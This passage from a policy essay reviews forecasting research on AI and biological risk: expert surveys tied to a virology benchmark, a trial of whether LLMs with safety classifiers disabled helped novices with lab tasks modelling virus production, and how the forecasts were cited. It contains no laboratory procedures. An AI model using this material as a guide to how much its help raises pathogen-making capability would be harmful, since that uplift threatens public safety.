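Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, wrote in a comment on *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute had completed private research on AI and cybersecurity risk and would publish some of it. The $483,850 could have paid for some of that research, the biological study, or both.

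### The survey on biological risk

The institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. It recruited the experts from the faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of the experts, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry about the subject more than most biologists do, but the superforecasters gave answers similar to the experts'.

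Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated that chance again for each of the thirteen capabilities, supposing that LLMs had reached the capability by early 2026. They also estimated the risk, with and without safeguards, if AI had enabled a certain share of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

| Supposition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
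|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| An LLM matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of orders | 0.4% |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a person or a model can work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. To reach the threshold, a model had to match the best of five teams of virologists.

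The figure in the third row of the table is slightly lower than the one in the second, but it ought to be higher. A world in which half of all non-experts can make a live virus seems much more dangerous than one in which a model answers difficult questions well. The difference could be noise, since each figure is the median of only 46 answers, but even equal figures would be odd. Participants were probably making a rough judgement on each question separately, rather than working through the same steps from capability to epidemic.

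Most participants thought no model would reach the virology threshold until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. According to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers ran the comparison with human teams because of the forecast results. TIME reports that participants didn't know that Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the study, was testing models for this ability. Some of their error may therefore have come from underestimating how good models already were, rather than how fast they would improve. The institute thinks LLMs had probably also met another of the thirteen conditions, on long written answers to questions about biological threats.

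### How much safeguards would help

Participants considered two kinds of safeguard. The first would require AI companies to keep the weights of their leading models (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and to protect the models against jailbreaks. The second would require companies that make genetic material to order to check their customers and look for suspicious requests. The median expert's estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if both were in place.

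AI had added 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk of 0.3%, and the safeguards removed 0.85 points, or about 89% of that increase. But AI's remaining contribution may be larger than this suggests, because the screening of orders would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, which should lower the baseline. If the risk with screening but without AI were 0.2%, a risk of 0.4% with both would mean that AI still doubled it.

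The reduction also depends on governments and companies adopting both measures. When TIME reported on the study in July 2025, suppliers of genetic material weren't legally required to screen what they made. A company that has published a model's weights can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

### Updating the risk once a model passes

The 0.3% baseline had to allow for the possibility that a model would pass the test. For someone whose estimates are consistent:

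overall risk = (chance of a pass × risk with a pass) + (chance of no pass × risk without one)

Suppose an expert puts the risk at 1.5% if a model passes by early 2026 and at 0.2% if none does. For her overall estimate to be 0.3%, she must think a pass has a chance of about 7.7%. In 100,000 imagined futures:

- A model passes in 7,700, and 1.5% of those, or about 115, have an epidemic in 2028.
- No model passes in the other 92,300, and 0.2% of those, or about 185, have an epidemic.
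- In total, 300 of the 100,000 futures have an epidemic, which is 0.3%.

When a model passes, she can rule out the 92,300 futures in which no model passes. An epidemic happens in about 115 of the remaining 7,700, so her estimate rises to 1.5%.

Her estimate rises fivefold only because the pass surprised her. A colleague might agree with her about the risk with and without a pass, but have thought a pass was 60% likely. His overall estimate would already have been 0.6 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 0.2% = 0.98%. When the model passed, he would also move to 1.5%, an increase of only about half.

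A TIME headline said that AI could make pandemics five times more likely. That multiple is a poor summary because it depends partly on how little people expected of AI beforehand. The new risk level, 1.5% a year, is easier to interpret. For an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, it means at least 1,500 expected deaths a year, compared with at least 300 at 0.3%.

The formula can also be used to check whether forecasts are consistent. A forecaster who puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk after a pass at 1.5% must give a pass at most a 20% chance, even if they put the risk without a pass at zero. Most of the experts apparently gave it a chance that low, since they forecast late dates for the virology test. The published medians needn't fit the formula exactly, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another.

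### Why the risk estimate may not follow the test

After o3 reached the threshold, forecasters who accepted the earlier conditional estimate should have put the risk near 1.5%. The best available check is a later survey by the institute. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. This question also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have made the risk slightly higher. The median estimate was again 0.3%, and three-quarters of the participants gave 1% or less.

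This doesn't prove that anyone failed to update, because the survey had a different group of participants. In 2025 the institute told TIME that it planned to ask the original experts again, which would be a much better test. Some of the new participants may not have known about o3's result. Others may have thought that new safeguards at AI companies offset part of the risk, as the first group had predicted they could. A conditional forecast can also fail for two more basic reasons when its condition comes true.

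#### The test may be a poor sign of the harm

A model that answers difficult questions about experiments doesn't necessarily help anyone carry one out. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls it an open question how performance on benchmarks such as its virology test translates into real-world risk. Anthropic, whose Claude models have improved on the same test, also argues that assessing AI's contribution to biological risk takes more than a test score. When the institute ran its survey, there was little evidence on the steps between test performance and real-world risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, found that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative or limited in their methods.

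As in the 2022 tournament, experts can agree on a score and still disagree about what it means. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how a model's ability to solve security puzzles would affect criminals' chances of developing malware. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a capable LLM would help them a great deal. Experts also disagreed about how solving puzzles relates to producing working malware. Some pointed out that a puzzle can take people a long time because it is tedious or depends on one piece of specialized knowledge, so solving it doesn't always require much general ability.

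The groups were too small for a reliable comparison, but the problem is likely to be worse in biology. A person can test a program on the computer where the model wrote it, but laboratory work also requires equipment, materials and practical skill.

#### The experts may have imagined a different world

Most participants didn't expect a model to pass the virology test for at least five years. When the institute asked them to suppose that one passed by early 2026, they may have imagined that AI had improved greatly at everything, including planning and hands-on help. A model that does well on this test but is otherwise only somewhat better than earlier models is much less alarming.

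Suppose an expert thinks these two kinds of world are equally likely if a model passes. She puts the risk at 2.7% in the world with the broad leap and at 0.3% in the world with only a better test score. Her conditional forecast is the average:

0.5 × 2.7% + 0.5 × 0.3% = 1.5%

If a model then passes without any broad leap, her estimate should be 0.3%, the same as her baseline. This is consistent with her earlier answer, because the test result came with information that the question didn't mention. This could explain why the later survey's median was no higher, though nobody has published evidence that participants reasoned this way.

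A researcher could reduce the problem by asking participants to estimate the risk under several combinations of results, such as a high test score with and without evidence that novices succeed in a laboratory. But each added detail multiplies the number of questions, and participants in the first study already had thirteen capabilities to consider.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A more direct sign of danger would be evidence that LLMs help people do the physical work of making a virus. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti's report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates the risk if such evidence appeared. Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten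 percentage points, and a separate study of operational risk also found significant effects. He equated this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. Experts and forecasters who reviewed his work gave similar median estimates, and in the full report he thanks the institute for helping to run a forecasting survey.

Righetti was also a senior author of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial of how LLMs affect novices' laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. The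 researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and chose a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

Of the 153 participants, 76 were randomly assigned to have internet access without LLMs. The other 77 had internet access and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

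The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the LLM group did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

Some of the other results were more favourable to LLMs. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They planned this last analysis only after the trial, because so few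 people had finished the core tasks, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

#### Why the models helped so little

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Participants may have learned more from watching someone handle equipment than from reading a description. LLMs gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes on a task that involved analysing genetic sequences. Novices often couldn't spot those mistakes, though a trained biologist might have.

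Participants may also have used the models badly. All of them had four hours of training in how to use LLMs, but 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a picture to a model. Yet on the cell-growing task, people who used LLMs more or uploaded more pictures didn't do noticeably better. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with LLMs came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

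#### What the trial can't rule out

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. The real rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The trial is more informative about large absolute gains. A rough calculation from the numbers of people who succeeded gives a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points for the effect of LLMs on the success rate in the core tasks. A gain of ten points, as in Righetti's scenario, therefore looks unlikely for these novices and models. His scenario involved a more dangerous virus and a complete process, so the comparison isn't exact.

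The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't require anyone to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because participants had only eight weeks, couldn't study the tasks between sessions, and had no one to ask for help. A determined attacker could spend much longer and might already have some training. Newer models could also help more than those in the trial, which date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

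The researchers name two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board and advised on aspects of the design, but had no authority over it. AI companies benefit from a finding that their models add little danger, but the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, and the blind assessment would have made it hard to favour either group.

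### What forecasters expected, and how they reacted

Parry and colleagues ran their survey alongside the trial and collected predictions before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, although they knew the most about the work. Perhaps they had forgotten how difficult it is for beginners. But only 17 virologists took part, so the differences between the groups of respondents could be due to chance.

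So the institute's forecasters made errors in opposite directions. In the first study they greatly overestimated how long models would take to do well on a biology test, and in the second they greatly overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory. Rosenberg also says forecasters tend to underestimate AI, with studies of this kind of help as an exception. The two errors partly cancel out in estimates of overall risk, since the test result came sooner than expected but probably meant less.

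Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 participants learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change seems reasonable, because the trial had little power to detect moderate benefits and covered only one part of what an attacker would have to do. Their answers also moved closer together, but this may be partly because they had seen one another's forecasts.

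Parry and colleagues then asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the LLM group completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of the internet group, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7%. If half succeeded, it was 1.3%. In the earlier study, the median estimate had risen to 1.5% based on a test score alone, without anyone succeeding in a laboratory. Either the two groups thought differently about AI, or people who had just seen LLMs do well on tests but fail to help in practice were less easily alarmed.

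They didn't expect the hypothetical results to come soon. Their median forecast for the LLM group's success rate was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

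## How the findings were used to judge AI's impact

Policymakers and journalists have cited the Forecasting Research Institute's work, but there is little public evidence that any study funded through the impacts call changed a decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on LEAP for two claims and states one of them less precisely than the underlying forecast. The institute's chief executive says its research has influenced AI companies' safety policies but can't share the details. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026 without giving a reason, though it still makes some forecasting grants.

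### Citing, calculating and deciding

LEAP's median forecast, for example, was that generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours in 2030. A ministry would be citing the forecast if it mentioned the figure in a report. An economist would be using it as an input if she assumed that AI saves a tenth of each assisted hour and so estimated a saving of 1.8% of all hours. A forecast of 9% would have halved her estimate. The forecast would have changed a decision if the ministry then spent more on retraining because of her estimate.

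Citations are easy to find but are weak evidence of influence, since a writer may cite a study to support a view they already held. Changed decisions matter most but are the hardest to document, because officials rarely explain which of the things they read changed their decision.

### LEAP in a report for policymakers

The safety report, written for governments by a large group of researchers under Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. Its chapter on AI in 2030 cites the LEAP paper for one claim about mathematics and another about self-driving cars.

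The chapter's mathematics claim is that experts expect major progress in problem-solving by 2027 or 2028. It cites LEAP's finding that "experts forecast a 50% chance that AI models will achieve 55% accuracy by 2027" on FrontierMath, and 75% accuracy by 2030. This supports the claim, since the best score was 19% when the panel answered. But the chapter calls the problems undergraduate-level, although some would take a doctoral student days, so readers may think the experts expected less progress than they did. The chapter also omits the experts' disagreement about 2030. A model has very probably passed 75% already, so anyone who planned around this forecast would be more than four years behind.

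The other claim is that "deployment of autonomous vehicle technology will still be limited in 2030", because of cultural resistance, infrastructure and regulation. The chapter uses it to show that adoption lags behind capability. LEAP's experts expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030. Deployment would be limited in that four trips in five would still have a human driver, but the self-driving share would be more than 70 times the 0.27% that panelists started from. The forecast could therefore also have illustrated how quickly adoption can happen.

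The chapter doesn't use either forecast in a calculation. It describes four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, that range from stalled to accelerating progress. It calls all four plausible but doesn't say how likely each one is. The chapter could have included LEAP's percentages for slow, moderate and rapid progress, but leaving them out was probably wise because many panelists may have misread that question.

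The chapter includes a conditional forecast of the kind Open Philanthropy had wanted, from METR's pilot study with the institute. However, no source links that study to the impacts call.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Only 18 people took part, so a few different answers could have changed these medians.

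The report also lists what researchers still lack, including a single, comprehensive overview of AI capabilities that is kept up to date. Open Philanthropy had asked for something very similar in 2023, but none of the known grants paid for it.

### Biological forecasts and company safeguards

The text of the report's section on biological weapons doesn't mention the institute's forecasts of biological risk, though they seem relevant. It instead cites a virology test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. It then says that the main gap in the evidence is "translating demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates". The institute had tried to fill this gap by asking experts how much the risk would rise if a model did well on SecureBio's virology test. The report doesn't explain the omission, but its writers may have thought that the median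 of 46 opinions was too weak to use.

The report also summarizes why three companies added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025:

- OpenAI treated two products, GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, as highly capable. It called this a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence.
- Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for stronger protection.
- Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning under the company's own framework.

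These explanations are about test results and caution, and none mentions an outside forecast. A forecast could still have affected how cautious the companies were.

The best-documented case of the biological forecasts changing what someone did is small. Researchers decided to compare AI models with teams of virologists because of the forecasters' answers, and they explained that this was the reason. But these researchers were working on the forecasting study themselves, and nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy's red-line or tripwire grant paid for it.

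Luca Righetti came close to using such forecasts as an input when he compared his own estimate of bioterrorism risk with those of experts and forecasters. However, he is not an outsider who found the forecasts useful. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, notes in his *comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that Righetti is a senior adviser to the institute and co-authored its biological study.

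### Economic forecasts at a central bank and in the press

The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the institute's separate survey of economists as a working paper by Karger and Kuusela (2026). Its publication there doesn't show that the bank adopted the findings, because Ezra Karger is also the institute's research director and the paper carries the usual notice that its views aren't necessarily the bank's. Karger and Kuusela thank Open Philanthropy for a grant but don't name a call. In an appendix, they compare their results with LEAP's. This uses LEAP to check other forecasts, though one of the people making the comparison helps run LEAP.

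The survey also covers policy. Experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers, while the public supported both those and broader measures, including a job guarantee and a universal basic income. A government could use such results. Karger and Kuusela thank attendees of a seminar at the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic projections for Congress. This shows that the office's staff heard about the work, but not that they used it.

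The summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares the survey's forecast that 58% of adults would be working or looking for work with the office's projection for 2050, which was much higher. If the office lowered its projection and cited the survey, that would be good evidence that the survey influenced it.

Journalists were more interested in the dramatic results. In HCAMag, a trade magazine for personnel managers, *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that "Roughly 10 million people could permanently leave the labor force by 2050." The article explains that this assumes very rapid progress in AI, but the headline omits this condition. When economists forecast what they expected to happen, they mostly stayed close to existing trends.

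Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast* uses the survey to suggest that economists' doubts about AI may be weakening. The survey is poor evidence for that, because a single round of questions can't show whether anyone has changed their mind, though repeating it with the same economists could.

Uses of the other funded studies are harder to find. Merali used his trial results in an estimate of national productivity, but there seems to be no public sign that a government or company has based a decision on his trials, REALM or Rethink Priorities' surveys. Part of the reason may be that policymakers want to know about the future. Rosenberg also argues that government reports can easily cite forecasts from the kinds of experts officials already consult, which LEAP was designed to provide.

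### Influence that outsiders can't check

Rosenberg was replying to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an essay by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold. The essay estimates that effective altruists, who try to give where their money does the most good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. That total is rough, and the writer accepted a correction about how much one organization had received. The essay's main complaint is that other causes have gotten hens out of cages or saved lives from malaria, while forecasting has few cases of "this forecasting happened, and now we have made demonstrably better decisions".

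Rosenberg answered with several examples, but most of them are private or have no clear link to the impacts call.

| What Rosenberg says the institute influenced | Public evidence | Link to the impacts call |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' policies on safeguards for more capable models | He can't share details | Possible, if the call paid for the biological study |
| Senior US national security officials, who took an interest in AI forecasting | He can't share details | None known; the work was on ForecastBench |
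| Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, through commissioned research | He doesn't name a grant that it changed | None known |
| Open Philanthropy's launch of the benchmark call | The call cites the institute's 2022 tournament | None; the tournament came first |
| Reports for policymakers | The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites LEAP | Strong; the call almost certainly paid for LEAP |

The benchmark call is the best example of the institute's forecasts affecting a funding decision. Rosenberg says Open Philanthropy told the institute that the 2022 tournament's results played a role in its decision to fund better tests. However, Open Philanthropy was the institute's own funder, and the tournament predated the impacts call.

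One reader responded to the claim about AI companies by saying that their safety policies weren't very good and would probably have been the same without the institute. The reader also worried that the institute's advice had made the policies worse, because superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had thought AI very unlikely to cause human extinction. Rosenberg answered that the work with companies was mostly about biological and cyber risks, on which experts and superforecasters tend to agree.

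Companies and security agencies could plausibly keep such advice private. But Rosenberg acknowledges that he has an interest in the answer, and outsiders can't tell whether a company changed a threshold or only held a meeting. A company safety policy that explained how the company had used a forecast would be much better evidence.

Rosenberg also thinks critics should compare the institute with organizations such as Epoch, whose data helps many people a little, which makes its impact hard to evaluate. Governments and philanthropists spend billions of dollars on AI policy, and he considers it reasonable to spend a very small share of that on better forecasts. If forecasts made $1 billion of spending 1% more effective, the gain would be worth $10 million, about as much as the institute's general support from Open Philanthropy. Hoping for such a gain isn't absurd, but nobody has measured one.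 Rosenberg says the impact of forecasting research has been "far from the dream I've long had for it".

### The funder's later grants and calls

In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy named governments and companies that were using tests from the benchmark call, but it doesn't seem to have published a similar account of what the impacts call achieved. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers often predict how their grants will turn out, so it may have private forecasts to compare with the results.

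Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* describes the $10,080,000 awarded in February 2025 as two grants over three years. They support research on how to forecast existential risks, estimates of those risks, and work on early warning signals. LEAP didn't begin until June 2025, so the grants were not a reward for its success. Open Philanthropy says they follow its December 2022 support. If the three years began with the award, they will end in early 2028, a few months before LEAP reaches its planned minimum of three years.

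On 25 February 2026, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It had invited proposals for AI tools that make forecasts or support sound reasoning, and had planned to spend $8–10 million on them. Applications had already closed, and it said it would probably support fewer of these projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Key forecasting grants continue through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI.

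Neither notice gives a reason. The closure could reflect disappointment with forecasting, a reorganization or something else, so it would be a guess to call it a judgment on LEAP. People who want money for AI forecasts used to compete mainly with other forecasters, but now they will presumably have to compete with people doing other kinds of work on AI.

In June 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals on global health and wellbeing in a world transformed by AI. *Funding Opportunity*, a notice from Arizona State University, lists the budget as $10–30 million, five to fifteen times the spending on the 2023 impacts call. Deena Mousa, the programme officer in charge, describes several possible futures. In one, AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years, and the difficulty becomes getting treatments approved and delivered to poor people. In another, automation eliminates the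 manufacturing and service exports that might have made poorer countries richer.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy had hoped that research would help settle what AI would do. Mousa doesn't expect applicants to resolve that uncertainty, and because of it she would rather bring people into the field than pay for research that applicants have fully planned in advance. She is also unlikely to fund a study unless it has a clear path to impact, for example because it would probably inform a particular person's decision. A trial with freelance translators might not have met that condition, since no particular person was waiting for the result.

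But Mousa works on priorities in global health, and her call also covers policy work, new organizations and practical preparation. No source presents her call as a lesson from the 2023 impacts call. LEAP's tenth survey asked about some of the same subjects, including infectious disease and growth in poorer countries, but it was still running in July, so its results can't have prompted Mousa's call.

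### Whether the funder chose which impacts to study

Open Philanthropy funded this research because it was worried about advanced AI, and those worries may have determined which impacts researchers studied. Even if every finding was correct, people who used the findings to judge AI's impact may still have known too little about other impacts.

There is some evidence of this in the grants. About 62% of the known money went to the expert panel and the red-line project, and Open Philanthropy's second description of the panel grant emphasizes potentially harmful capabilities. None of the seven grants was mainly about bad medical advice or poor performance in less common languages and cultures, both of which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers. In one study it cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. In another, models correctly answered 79% of questions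 about everyday American culture but 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

Open Philanthropy also had close ties to its largest grantee. Karger advised on the text of the call, and Open Philanthropy had given the institute a $75,000 prize for its write-up of the 2022 tournament and $150,000 for a project with forecasters who disagreed about AI. An organization that depends so much on one donor has a reason to choose questions the donor cares about.

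However, about 38% of the money went to trials, surveys and use cases that mostly concerned ordinary work and daily life. LEAP also covers topics such as jobs, electricity and self-driving cars. Murphy and colleagues list Arvind Narayanan as a co-author. He also co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay predicting that AI will spread through society gradually.

The findings haven't given much support to people who expect an upheaval. The average economist in the institute's survey gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI, yet economists didn't expect major departures from economic trends. Rosenberg was surprised that so few experts predicted the kind of transformation AI company leaders describe. The reader who criticized his work with companies thought the institute's forecasts were too reassuring, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the funder had paid for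 alarming answers.

This is good evidence that the funder didn't dictate the results, but it doesn't show whether the funder narrowed the range of topics. Asking about a danger can draw attention to it, whatever the answer is. Conditional questions are particularly likely to do this, because a journalist can report the answer without the condition, as HCAMag's headline did.

Rosenberg now wants to collect more forecasts from people who expect AI to transform the world, so the institute can compare their accuracy with that of people who expect gradual change. The comparison would be useful, provided the institute reported the new forecasts separately from those of LEAP's existing panel.
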